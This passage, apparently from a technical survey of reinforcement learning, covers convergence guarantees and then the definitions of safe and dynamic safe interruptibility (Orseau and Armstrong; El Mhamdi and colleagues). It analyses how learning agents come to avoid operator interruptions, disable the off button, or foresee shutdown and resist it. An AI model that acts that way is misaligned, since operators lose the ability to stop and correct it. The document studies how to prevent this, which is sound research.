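Truncation, which caps the estimates used in the targets, makes linear Q-learning provably stable. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) reports that the number of samples needed to reach accuracy ξ, apart from an error due to the approximation, then grows roughly as 1/ξ². That error can be large. If the designer of the two-state task knows only that rewards never exceed 1, the cap is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Starting from w = 1, the weight grows to 5.4 and stays there. The estimates are then 5.4 for state 1 and, after truncation,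 10 for state 2, while both true values are 0.

Regularisation adds a term to every update that pulls the weights towards zero. If this term has strength λ, the factor for an update at state 1 becomes 1 + α(2γ − 1 − λ), so w shrinks if λ is above 0.8. Zero is the correct weight in this example, but regularisation can also make a value wrong. For an action that ends the task with a reward of 10, and whose only feature is 1, the same update with λ = 1 converges to 5 instead of 10.

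Normalisation rescales features to a standard size. Giving both states a feature of 1 would remove the divergence in the two-state example, but the agent could no longer assign them different values. Real networks have many features, so they lose much less of their ability to tell states apart. Gallici and colleagues (2025) proved in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* that regularisation techniques such as layer normalisation can make temporal difference learning converge without a target network, even with off-policy data. This convergence does not by itself guarantee that the limit is near Q*.

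Other proofs for neural networks rely on strong assumptions. According to Liu and colleagues, they all change the algorithm, and some also assume that the agent already behaves almost optimally. Another common assumption is Bellman completeness: whenever the network can represent a set of values Q, it can also represent TQ. The projection then leaves TQ unchanged, so the update is still a contraction. The two-state example violates this assumption because T turns w and 2w into two equal values. Wang's theorem covers a network only if training changes just the output layer and the fixed features below it meet his conditions.

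In practice, full deep Q-networks often train stably and reach good policies, but no general theorem explains why. SARSA has a similar record. Liang and colleagues (2015) used it with linear features and ε = 0.01 to play Atari video games, a setting where chattering is theoretically possible.

The table sets these guarantees beside those for a lookup table.

| Setting | Algorithm | Guarantee | Distance from optimality |
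|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Q-learning; SARSA with fading exploration | Values converge to a point | Zero in the limit |
| State aggregation, fixed exploring policy | Q-learning | Values converge to a point | Bounded; zero if the groups can represent Q* |
| State aggregation, policy follows the values | Q-learning | Values converge to a region around Q* | Bounded; chattering possible |
| Linear features, fixed policy that covers all greedy policies | Q-learning | Weights converge to a point | No bound proved |
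| Linear features, near-greedy softmax that ignores the size of large weights | Q-learning | Weights converge to a bounded set | No bound proved |
| Linear features, target network and truncation | Modified Q-learning | Stable | Includes an approximation error that can be large |
| Linear features, ε-greedy policy fixed within each episode | SARSA | Weights converge to a region | Bound too loose to be useful |
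| Linear features, policy that changes smoothly enough | SARSA | Weights converge to a point | No bound proved; policy may have to stay close to random |
| Linear features, steeper policy, small rewards, limited weights | SARSA | Weights converge in expectation to a region | Nothing proved about the policy |
| Deep network as commonly used | Deep Q-network | No general guarantee | Unknown; often good in practice |

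## Safe interruptibility, a definition that rests on optimality

An operator who supervises a learning agent sometimes has to override it, for example to turn a robot away from a cliff. The agent keeps learning while this happens. If overrides cost it reward, it may learn to stay away from the places where they occur, or to disable the button that triggers them. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, proposed a definition that rules this out, along with the opposite fault of seeking interruptions. (Laurent Orseau worked at Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.)

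In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so the robot gets nothing. Trying to carry in a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside, although the operator only meant to keep it dry.

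Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function describes the task correctly. Their definition concerns only the bias that interruptions add. If a robot's rewards are wrong and encourage misbehavior, it will learn to misbehave when the operator isn't interrupting it, even if it meets the definition.

### Overriding the action instead of changing the task

Deleting the records of interrupted episodes to correct for the interruptions introduces another bias. The post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives a counterexample, and a simpler case shows the same problem. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 half the time and otherwise leads to a bad state with no reward, while action b always gives 0.6. Action b is better, since a averages only 0.5. If the operator interrupts every episode that reaches the bad state, and the agent deletes those episodes, the remaining records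 show a giving 1 every time. The agent then prefers a and is interrupted in half its episodes. Interrupting only 90% of the bad episodes barely helps, because the average reward for a in the remaining records is still about 0.91.

Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function, I(s), says whether state s calls for an interruption. It might be 1 when the operator's signal has arrived or the robot is at the edge of a cliff, and 0 otherwise. Values in between are allowed too.
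- The interruption probability, θ, is an upper bound on the chance that a requested interruption takes effect at a given step.
- The interruption policy, π^INT, is what the agent then follows, such as stopping or stepping back.

The policy that the agent would otherwise follow is the base policy, π. Together these give the interruptible policy:

INT_θ(π)(a|s) = θ I(s) π^INT(a|s) + [1 − θ I(s)] π(a|s)

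For example, suppose the base policy steps forward 95% of the time, the interruption policy always stops, I is 1 and θ is 0.9. The agent then steps forward with probability 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5%.

θ and I govern whether the agent's own controller acts on the interruption signal once it has arrived, so Orseau and Armstrong count them as part of the agent. The chance that a human presses the button is a separate quantity that belongs to the environment.

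The distinction determines what the agent learns from an override. When the operator carries the warehouse robot indoors, the action "carry a box" leads half the time to a different next state and a different reward. The override has changed P and R, so a learner that estimates action values will correctly estimate those of the altered task. If the signal instead makes the robot turn round and drive indoors by itself, the robot updates its entry for turning round, and the rewards and transitions for carrying a box stay the same. The MDP is the same with or without the operator, who affects only how often the agent takes each action. The convergence proofs established that those frequencies do not change Q-learning's limit. This works only for overrides the agent could have carried out as its own actions.

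### From asymptotic optimality to safe interruptibility

The definition builds on asymptotic optimality, a notion that Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, developed for worlds that need not be MDPs. Let V_t(π) be the expected return from step t onwards under policy π, given everything that has happened so far, and let π* be the optimal policy. The agent's policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

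V_t(π*) − V_t(π) → 0

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first t steps goes to zero, even if the gap itself does not. Suppose an agent on the two-button machine always presses A, except at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it presses B. The gap is at least 1 at each of those steps, so the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal. But it presses B only 1,000 times in the first million steps, so the average gap by then is about 0.01, and it keeps falling toward zero. The agent is therefore weakly asymptotically optimal, although it never stops making mistakes.

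Both values start from the situation the agent has reached, so the comparison ignores whatever the agent lost on the way there. Lattimore and Hutter pointed out that this means an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better there. Orseau and Armstrong's theorems about Q-learning and SARSA avoid this problem by assuming a finite MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

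With interruptions, the policy that produces the agent's history differs from the policy being evaluated. Orseau and Armstrong let the interruptible policy INT_θ(π) produce the history up to step t, then compare how the base policy π and π* would perform from that point without further interruptions. If the gap between them goes to zero, π is an asymptotically optimal extension of INT_θ(π).

A base policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function I and every interruption policy π^INT, there is a sequence of interruption probabilities θ_t tending to 1 such that π is an asymptotically optimal extension of INT_θ(π). The strong and weak versions of this definition use the strong and weak forms of optimality.

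The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explained in a 2016 announcement that the aim is for the agent to act as though it will never be interrupted again, no matter how often its operator has interrupted it. MIRI treated this as one part of corrigibility, the broader property of an agent that helps its operators correct or replace it.

The definition depends on optimality because it compares the agent with π*, the best possible policy for the uninterrupted task, rather than with the same agent without interruptions. It covers every initiation function, including I = 0, under which nobody ever interrupts the agent. In that case INT_θ(π) = π, and the condition reduces to π being asymptotically optimal. An agent that does not become optimal when left alone therefore cannot be safely interruptible.

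A Q-learning agent with constant ε fails the definition because its exploratory presses keep its return on the two-button machine below the optimum. An agent that presses buttons at random and learns nothing also fails, even though no number of interruptions could lead it to avoid them.

### Two states and an agent that stays away

Orseau and Armstrong used a two-state MDP to show how maximising reward can lead an agent to avoid interruption. The agent starts in state s1, and γ is 0.5. Action a always gives a reward of 1, and in s1 it leads to s2. Action b gives 0.9 in s1 and leaves the agent there. In s2, b gives 0, and the operator interrupts the agent by forcing it to take b.

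Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Always taking b in s1 is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, so a is better.

Now let the operator request an interruption whenever the agent is in s2. The step in s2 then gives a reward only if the request fails, and no later step gives more than 1. Taking a in s1 is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.5 (1 − θ) + 0.5 = 2 − θ/2

This is below 1.8 when θ exceeds 0.4. If both actions in s2 lead back to s1, the exact value is 2 − 2θ/3, and avoidance is best when θ exceeds 0.3.

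Since θ must approach 1, it eventually passes any such threshold. From then on, the reward-maximizing policy always takes b in s1 and never enters s2. In s1, the optimal policy for the uninterrupted task has value 2 and the avoiding policy has value 1.8. The gap is 0.2 at every step, so the average gap is also 0.2 and the avoiding policy fails even the weak version of the definition.

SARSA learns this avoiding policy, because its target uses the next action the agent takes, whether or not the operator forced it. Apart from the effect of exploration, the average next-state value in SARSA's target is

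θ I(s′) Σ_b π^INT(b|s′) Q(s′,b) + [1 − θ I(s′)] max_b Q(s′,b)

The contraction argument for ordinary SARSA also applies here. As exploration fades and θ approaches 1, the table converges to the fixed point for the case where interruption is certain. At that fixed point, the entry for b in s1 is 1.8 and the entry for a is at most 1.45, so the agent stays in s1, where nobody interrupts it. SARSA's estimates are correct, because b does earn more when the operator nearly always overrides the agent in s2.

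### Why Q-learning qualifies

In s1, Q-learning's values converge to 2 for a and 1.9 for b, however often the operator takes over. The general proof needs int-GLIE, Orseau and Armstrong's version of the GLIE condition that allows for interruptions. It requires the base policy to become greedy in the limit and the interruptible policy to try every action in every state infinitely often.

The theorem follows in a few steps. The interruptible policy provides infinite exploration, so with suitable step sizes the table converges to Q* with probability 1. The base policy becomes greedy with respect to this table, so its value approaches the optimal value from every state, including those the operator has steered the agent into. This satisfies the strong version of the definition, provided θ tends to 1.

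In the two-state task, the Q-learning agent keeps entering s2, where the operator nearly always overrides it. If b in s2 leads back to s1, the agent gets a return of about 1.33, although it would have gotten 1.8 by staying in s1. The definition requires this loss, since a safely interruptible agent has to ignore how much future interruptions will reduce its return.

None of this is difficult for an agent that has finished learning. A designer could let Q-learning or SARSA converge first and allow interruptions only afterwards. Orseau and Armstrong were concerned with agents that keep learning while an operator may interrupt them.

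For such an agent, the button cannot work every time from the start, even with Q-learning. Suppose the table starts at 0 and every request in s2 succeeds. The agent then never takes a in s2, so that entry stays at 0 instead of rising to 2. The entry for b in s2 can reach at most 0.9 and the entry for a in s1 at most 1.45. This is less than the 1.8 for b in s1, so the Q-learning agent avoids s2, just as SARSA does. If the untried entry had started at 10, the entry for a in s1 would rise to 6 and the agent would seek out s2. Interruptions bias Q-learning only by cutting off exploration, which is why the definition lets θ approach 1 gradually.

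### Safe-Sarsa

SARSA needs one change to be safely interruptible. Safe-Sarsa keeps the target r + γQ(s′,a′) but draws a′ from the base policy in s′, even if the agent then takes a different action.

Suppose the agent takes a in s1, arrives in s2, and the operator forces b. If the table holds the optimal values, the entries in s2 are 2 for a and 1 for b. SARSA's target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, which lowers the entry for a in s1. Safe-Sarsa instead uses the action the base policy would have chosen in s2, which is almost always a, so its target is usually 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The agent still updates the entry for the forced action, using the reward and next state that followed, so it learns what that action does.

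θ no longer appears in the average target, which is the same as for SARSA without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong therefore conclude that Safe-Sarsa's table converges to Q* under an int-GLIE policy, and that Safe-Sarsa meets the strong version of the definition. Unlike Q-learning, it still needs fading exploration to get its values right.

The repair applies to single-step SARSA. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) lists a safe version of multi-step SARSA as an open problem. It suggests starting with tasks of limited length, where erasing the effects of interrupted trials from the table might be feasible.

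### How often the button has to fail

Orseau and Armstrong gave two schedules that satisfy int-GLIE for ε-greedy base policies. One depends on n, the number of visits to the current state:

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n, with c and c′ above 0 and at most 1

With m actions, the agent takes each action at the n-th visit with probability at least (1/m) × ε × (1 − θ) = cc′/(mn). These probabilities sum to infinity, so by the lemma that Singh and colleagues used for ordinary exploration, the agent tries every action infinitely often.

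The guarantee is weak in practice. Suppose c = c′ = 1, there are two actions, and the operator requests an interruption at every visit. If an action is not greedy and the operator never forces it, the agent takes it with probability 1/(2n) at the n-th visit, so the expected number of tries in 10,000 visits is about five. Without interruptions, the same ε would give about 99. After five tries with step sizes of 1/(k+1), a sixth of the weight in the action's Q-value is still on its starting value. The expected number of tries reaches ten only after about 270 million visits.

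The operator's button does not always work. Requests never succeed at the first visit, half succeed at the fourth, and 90% succeed at the hundredth. About 199 of the first 10,000 requests fail, and the number of failures grows without limit. The agent makes its own choices only when a request fails, so making the button more reliable slows its learning.

The other schedule sets ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t, using total time t instead of visits. In a task with one state and two actions, with both constants set to 1, the agent takes the non-greedy action at step 10,000 with probability about 0.6%, compared with 0.005% under the first schedule. But 11% of requests still fail at that step, compared with 1% under the first schedule.

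Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ could rise faster without losing convergence. Åslund and colleagues partly answered this by showing that θ = 1 − c′/n, with c′ between 0 and 1, rises slowly enough if the base policy never stops exploring. With c′ = 0.5, about five of the first 10,000 requests fail, compared with 99 under the square-root schedule with the same constant. But a base policy that explores forever usually fails Orseau and Armstrong's definition, which requires optimality.

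### All deterministic computable environments

Finite MDPs are a narrow class, but Orseau and Armstrong also proved a result for every deterministic environment that a computer program could generate. They adapted an agent from Lattimore and Hutter that works through a list of all such environments, follows the optimal policy for the first one that fits its history, and occasionally explores at random for about log t steps in a row. Their version starts these bursts more often and keeps its policy fixed between them. With θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), bursts long enough to expose any wrong model that matters escape interruption infinitely often, and the agent is weakly safely interruptible. About 7% of interruption requests still fail after a million steps, and the agent is uncomputable, so nobody could build it. Lattimore and Hutter had proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically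 optimal in this class for any computable discount function. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) later presented a randomised agent that achieves strong asymptotic optimality, even in random environments, provided that it does not grow ever more farsighted, but the theorem does not cover agents that are interrupted.

### What the definition leaves open

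Orseau and Armstrong offered their universal agent as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, disagreed in *Interruptibility* (2017). He argued that the approach changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it would not help with an agent that foresees being switched off and realises that it has to keep running to achieve its goals. The universal agent plans ahead, but interruptions never appear in its plans, because every model on its list describes the environment alone and the interruptions are part of the agent. The theorem therefore covers planners that do not consider their own override, and Yudkowsky's objection still applies to planners that can reason about it.

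An agent that is indifferent to interruptions may still disable the button as a side effect. The optimal policy for the uninterrupted task gains nothing by disabling the button, but it takes the shortest route to a box even if that route runs over the button's cable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" for a much stronger property. Operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. By contrast, under Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, an interruption request can fail at any stage of learning.

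This indifference is a drawback when interruptions are predictable. If the operator stops a robot at two o'clock every night, the robot should put down its load beforehand, but an agent that acts as though it will never be interrupted won't do this. Orseau and Armstrong thought that scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution.

The definition also does not limit the agent's behavior at any finite time. In the two-state task, suppose a Q-learning agent's table starts at 0 and the entry for b in s1 has settled near 1.8. The agent avoids s2 until its entry for a in s2 passes 1.6. The operator forces b in s2, so only failed requests can raise that entry. A slower schedule or a badly chosen step size could make the agent avoid s2 for longer than any real deployment, and it would still count as safely interruptible.

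The results also leave out policy-search methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly, according to the returns it has produced, instead of ranking actions by estimated values. Those returns include whatever followed an interruption, and these methods have no next-action term that could be replaced, as Safe-Sarsa does with Sarsa's. Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible.

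A learner without a convergence theorem, such as a deep Q-network, cannot be proved safely interruptible, because nobody has shown that it becomes optimal even when it is never interrupted. Where values converge to something other than Q*, as they can with state aggregation or linear features, the agent may fail the definition even if interruptions had no influence on it. Dynamic safe interruptibility, which El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed in 2017, constrains how interruptions affect exploration and the update rule, and does not compare the agent with π*.

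## Dynamic safe interruptibility, a definition without optimality

An agent that learns alongside other learning agents may have no fixed optimal policy to converge to. The best speed for a car depends on how the car in front drives, and if that car is learning too, the best speed keeps changing. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) argued that Orseau and Armstrong's definition does not suit such systems because it relies on the agent learning an optimal policy.

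El Mhamdi and colleagues model several learners as a Markov game, which extends the MDP to m agents. All the agents observe the state and act at the same time, and their joint action determines the next state and each agent's reward. If all but one keep their policies fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary MDP. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this reduction is the standard justification for using single-agent algorithms in multi-agent tasks, but that it fails when the other agents are learning.

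The usual substitute for an optimum is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Learners have no general guarantee of reaching one, even in simple games.

A single learner can face a similar problem if its environment reacts to its policy as well as its actions, as other drivers do once they know that a type of self-driving car always gives way. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, proved that in such environments, value-based learners that keep exploring and become greedy can converge only to a policy that always chooses the best action given that policy. Sometimes no optimal policy has this property. In one of their examples, always choosing the first of two options gives a reward of 10. But under any given policy, the second option gives 5 more than the first,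 so a learner can converge only to always choosing the second, which gives a reward of 5.

### Two cars and a driver who stops braking

El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the problem of interruptions with two self-driving cars on an endless road that is too narrow for overtaking. Adam sits in the front car and Bob in the one behind. The cars get a reward for going fast and a penalty for driving too close to the car in front, so without interruptions they learn to go fast and keep far apart. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, but never when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob never interrupts his car.

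Adam's braking slows both cars. Suppose Bob's car gets a reward of 10 per minute for driving fast at a safe distance, 9 for driving fast but too close, and 2 while Adam is braking. If Adam brakes for a fraction p of the time when he has room, keeping a safe distance earns 10 − 8p per minute on average. Once p exceeds one-eighth, Bob's car earns more by tailgating, and Adam stops braking because he no longer has room. If it then snows and Adam needs to slow down, he can't do so safely.

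Using a safely interruptible single-agent algorithm in each car would not prevent this. When Adam overrides his own car, that car records the forced action as its own, and its task stays the same. But the task changes for Bob's car, because keeping its distance now leads to a different next state and reward. The warehouse robot's task also changed when its operator carried it indoors.

Adam could also brake on purpose to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit. El Mhamdi and colleagues wanted learners to withstand malicious operators as well as careful ones, so their definition has to hold for every pattern of interruptions.

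### The two conditions

Each agent i has its own table Q^(i) and its own interruption scheme. The learners are dynamically safely interruptible if they meet two conditions for every initiation function and every interruption policy. The exploration condition is that some sequence of interruption probabilities θ_t tends to 1 and still satisfies

for every state s, joint action a and time T, there is a t > T with s_t = s and a_t = a

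In other words, the agents take every joint action in every state infinitely often. The update condition is that for every agent i, time t and possible table q,

P(Q^(i)_{t+1} = q | Q^(1)_t, …, Q^(m)_t, s_t, a_t, θ) = P(Q^(i)_{t+1} = q | Q^(1)_t, …, Q^(m)_t, s_t, a_t)

Here a_t is the action that agent i records, which may be the joint action or only the agent's own. Given all the current tables, the state and the recorded action, knowing θ does not help predict the agent's next table.

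The update condition replaces optimality. Because it concerns one update at a time, it applies both to an agent that has learned for ten steps and to one whose values will never converge. If no update depends on θ, the learning rule also has the same fixed points with and without interruptions (the tables that the average update leaves unchanged), so interruptions cannot add new tables for the values to converge to.

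When step sizes depend on visit counts, such as 1/k for the k-th try of an action, interruptions affect k, so the condition has to treat k as known too. El Mhamdi and colleagues' Q-learning formula avoids this issue because its step sizes depend only on time.

### Neutral learning rules

El Mhamdi and colleagues call a learning rule neutral if θ does not appear in the update formula and the experience it uses does not depend on θ, given the state, the joint action and the current tables.

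The two-state task from the previous section shows which rules qualify. Suppose the table holds the optimal values (2 for a and 1 for b in s2), the base policy is greedy, and the operator forces b in s2 with probability θ. The targets for a in s1 are then as follows.

| Rule | Target if θ = 0 | Target if θ = 0.9 | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| SARSA | 2 | 1.5 with probability 90%, otherwise 2 | No |
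| Expected SARSA, averaging over the interruptible policy | 2 | 1.55 | No |
| Safe-Sarsa | 2 | 2 | Yes |

Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa satisfy the definition because neither uses the next action actually taken, which the operator may have forced. SARSA's experience includes that action, and this version of Expected SARSA has θ in its formula because it weights the next actions by their actual probabilities.

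### Exploration when every agent has a button

A neutral rule does not help satisfy the exploration condition, which becomes harder to meet as the number of agents grows. In the worst case, operators try to interrupt every agent at every step. For the agents to take a joint action in which no agent's action is greedy or forced, they must all go uninterrupted and explore at the same time, which happens with probability proportional to [ε(1 − θ)]^m.

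In one of the two schedules El Mhamdi and colleagues offer, ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t. This schedule works for any number of agents because any fixed power of 1/log t has an infinite sum.

The other schedule, which depends on the number n of visits to the current state, contains an error:

ε = c/n^(1/m) and θ = 1 − c′/n^(1/m)

Both ε^m and (1 − θ)^m are then proportional to 1/n. Their product is proportional to 1/n², which has a finite sum, but the proof has 1/n instead. With two agents, two actions each and both constants set to 1, the agents would take a joint action of this kind only 0.41 times on average in an infinite run. Replacing the m-th root of n with the 2m-th root repairs the proof. For a single agent, this gives Orseau and Armstrong's square-root schedule.

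The buttons become reliable very slowly under the repaired schedule. With ten agents and both constants set to 1, each agent still ignores about half of its operator's requests at the millionth visit to a state. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect faster schedules to be usable in practice, since operators will seldom try to interrupt every agent at every step.

### Agents that observe every action

In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) distinguished two ways of applying Q-learning to several agents. A joint-action learner keeps a Q-value for every joint action, so it has to observe every agent's action. An independent learner keeps Q-values only for its own actions and ignores the other agents.

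Joint-action learners with a neutral rule are dynamically safely interruptible, provided that ε and θ follow a suitable schedule. In the proof, El Mhamdi and colleagues write the probability of a given new table as a sum, over all possible rewards r and next states s′, of

P(new table | current tables, s, a, r, s′) × P(r, s′ | s, a)

The first factor does not depend on θ because the rule is neutral. The second doesn't either, because interruptions affect which joint action the agents take but not its consequences. The theorem also covers a single agent, whose action is the whole joint action.

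If Bob's car is a joint-action learner, it has one entry for keeping its distance while Adam's car brakes and another for keeping its distance while Adam's car drives on. Adam's habits affect how often Bob's car updates each entry but do not bias the updates.

Bob's car still has to choose an action without knowing what Adam's car will do. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners predict what other agents will do from how often those agents took each action in the past. If Bob's car kept such frequencies for every state, it would predict that Adam's car brakes when there is room and drives on when Bob's car is close. It would then tailgate, even though every update to its table had met the update condition. El Mhamdi and colleagues recognised that predicting other agents brings back the dependence on interruptions, and suggested extending the update condition to everything the policy depends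 on. They also mention two neutral rules for agents with conflicting interests, Nash-Q and minimax Q-learning, but these require each agent to know the others' tables.

Agents don't need to predict each other's actions if they all share one reward and each state has a single best joint action. Each agent can then play its part in the joint action with the highest Q-value. Together they behave like one Q-learner that controls every agent, so the ordinary convergence theorem applies.

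But joint tables quickly become too large. With ten agents and five actions each, a joint table needs about 9.8 million entries per state, while an independent learner's table needs five.

### Agents that observe only their own actions

Independent Q-learners fail the update condition even in a game with one state. In the example that El Mhamdi and colleagues use, agents a and b each choose 0 or 1, and both get the reward shown:

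| | b takes 0 | b takes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a takes 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a takes 1 | 0 | 1 |

The operators always try to force a to take 0 and b to take 1. With γ = 0, each target is the reward. Suppose b's table favours 1. When a takes 0, it gets a reward only if b is not interrupted, explores and picks 0, which has probability (1 − θ)ε/2. The distribution of a's next table therefore depends on θ. Q-learning is still a neutral rule here, because neutrality takes the joint action as given. But a records only its own action, so the update condition does not hold b's action fixed.

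The effect is larger if b's table favours 0. With ε = 0.1 and no interruptions, agent a earns an average of 0.95 by taking 0 and 0.05 by taking 1. With θ = 0.9, these averages become 0.095 and 0.905, so agent a learns to take 1 instead.

As θ approaches 1, each agent learns the best reply to the action that the operator forces on the other, so agent a comes to prefer action 1 and agent b action 0. If the interruptions then stopped, the agents would follow these preferences, fail to match and get nothing until they relearned. Claus and Boutilier had stated a theorem, with an informal proof, that independent learners in shared-reward games of this kind play an equilibrium with probability approaching 1 if exploration fades suitably. El Mhamdi and colleagues concluded that this guarantee does not hold under interruptions.

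They based their example on Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, in which two agents also share one reward and the penalty k is zero or negative:

| | b takes 0 | b takes 1 | b takes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a takes 0 | 10 | 0 | k |
| a takes 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| a takes 2 | k | 0 | 10 |

The game has three equilibria in which the agents do not randomise: both take 0, both take 1, or both take 2. When both take 1 they get only 2, but neither gains by changing its action alone. Early in learning, while b still acts almost at random, agent a averages (10 + k)/3 from action 0 or action 2, and 2/3 from action 1. Action 1 therefore looks best when k is below −8. With k = −100, Claus and Boutilier considered it virtually certain that the agents would settle on 1.

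Interruptions can have the same effect without any penalty. Suppose k is 0, both agents have learned to take action 0, and an operator starts forcing agent b to take action 1 in 90% of rounds. Ignoring exploration, agent a now earns an average of 1 from action 0 and 1.8 from action 1. Agent a therefore switches to action 1, which makes action 1 the best reply for agent b too. When the interruptions stop, both agents keep taking action 1 and get 2 per round instead of 10.

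### Discarding interrupted steps

Independent learners can meet the definition if they can identify interrupted steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues assume that after every step, each agent receives a signal showing whether an operator interrupted any agent during that step. The agents update their tables only from steps without interruptions.

Deleting whole interrupted episodes biases what an agent learns, as the previous section showed, but discarding single interrupted steps does not if the interruptions follow the model. In the model, whether an interruption takes effect depends on the state and a random draw, not on the agents' intended actions. At a step without interruptions, every agent has therefore chosen from its base policy, so given the current tables, the rewards and next states that follow an agent's action have the same distribution as in a system without interruptions.

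In the previous section's example, deleting episodes removed the steps where action a led to a bad state. An agent that discards only the interrupted steps keeps those steps, so its entry for action a still tends to the true average of 0.5.

The exploration condition survives too, because the proof for the schedules counted only steps at which no agent was interrupted.

A reviewer for NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), objected that the probability of no interruption should depend on the other agents' actions, and so could not move outside a sum over those actions. In the preprint's version of the proof, El Mhamdi and colleagues multiply the probability of no interruption by the probability of the other agents' actions given no interruption. This product is the joint probability,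 and its first factor is the same for every term, so that factor can move outside the sum.

The result depends on operators not reacting to what an agent is about to do. Suppose Adam takes over only when he sees that his car is about to accelerate. The remaining steps then contain too few accelerations, and Bob's car learns to expect the car in front to be more cautious than it really is.

The signal may also be hard to provide. One reviewer noted that cars of different makes might not exchange information about interruptions. Another thought that discarding the steps was "overly strong", and it can waste a lot of data. If operators interrupt each agent independently with probability 0.9, two agents keep 1% of their steps, and ten agents keep one in ten billion.

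### Neither definition implies the other

A reviewer also asked whether dynamic safe interruptibility implies Orseau and Armstrong's original property, follows from it, or neither. Two single-agent examples show that the answer is neither. (The argument is original here and comes from neither the paper nor its reviews.)

An agent on the two-button machine starts with a table of 0 for A and 5 for B and never changes it. The agent follows the logarithmic schedule, so it presses both buttons infinitely often, and its next table is always the same as its current one, whatever θ is. It is therefore dynamically safely interruptible. But it fails the original definition, because as exploration fades it presses B almost all the time and its return approaches 0, while the optimal return is 10.

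Q-learning with a constant ε is a less artificial example. It fails the original definition, as the previous section showed, but can meet both conditions of the new one.

An agent can also meet the original definition and fail the new one. Suppose a Q-learning agent subtracts 1000/t from its target at step t if the operator overrides its next action. The penalty fades to zero, so the table still converges to Q*, by the same lemma that Singh and colleagues used for SARSA's fading error. With suitable exploration the base policy becomes optimal, which satisfies the original definition. The agent fails the new one because the probability that an update includes the penalty depends on θ. In the two-state task, the penalty at step 1,000 is still 1, ten times the gap between the optimal values of the two actions in s1. The agent could therefore spend a long time avoiding s2, where the operator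 interrupts it, and still count as safely interruptible under the original definition.

Tabular Q-learning can satisfy both definitions because its table also converges to Q* and its base policy can become greedy. Dynamic safe interruptibility keeps the part of Orseau and Armstrong's argument about interruptions and drops the part about learning to act well.

### Incompetence and steering

Because the new definition doesn't require optimality, an agent can meet it and still act badly whenever the operator hands back control. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) reports that interruptions increased the risk of collision after handback in simulated or real drone navigation with recurrent policies, which carry a memory from step to step.

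Discarding interrupted steps can add to the problem. Bob's car discards the steps in which Adam brakes, so it may learn little about how to respond when the car in front slows suddenly.

El Mhamdi and colleagues concede that interruptions can also still push the values towards one of several equilibria, by making agents update some entries more often than others.

For example, suppose two independent learners stand at a fork, and each chooses left or right. If their choices differ, the round ends without a reward. If the choices match, both agents enter the room on that side, where the next step earns each of them 1 in the left room or 2 in the right room and ends the round. All Q-values start at 0, and γ is 0.9. Early on, the operators often force both agents left. The agents discard the forced step at the fork but keep the step inside the room, where nobody interrupts them, so they learn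 that the left room is worth 1.

When the agents later choose freely, matching on the left has a target of up to 0.9, while matching on the right has a target of 0 until they have learned what the right room is worth. They are therefore more likely to settle on the left. Once they have, neither agent gains by switching alone, because with ε = 0.1, going left earns 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 on average and going right earns at most 0.05 × 1.8 = 0.09. The agents get half the reward they could have had, even though every update met the update condition. Joint-action learners would recover from the same start, because their entry for both going right would eventually reach 1.8, twice the entry for both going left.

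## Interrupted learners in experiments and with approximate values

An interrupted agent's learned behavior depends on which equation its values end up satisfying. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analyzed this for agents with lookup tables, covering many more kinds of override than Orseau and Armstrong considered. Their theory predicts the behavior of small tabular agents well. But when states share parameters, an override can change an agent's policy even if the agent's update rule ignores the override.

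### When the executed action is not the chosen one

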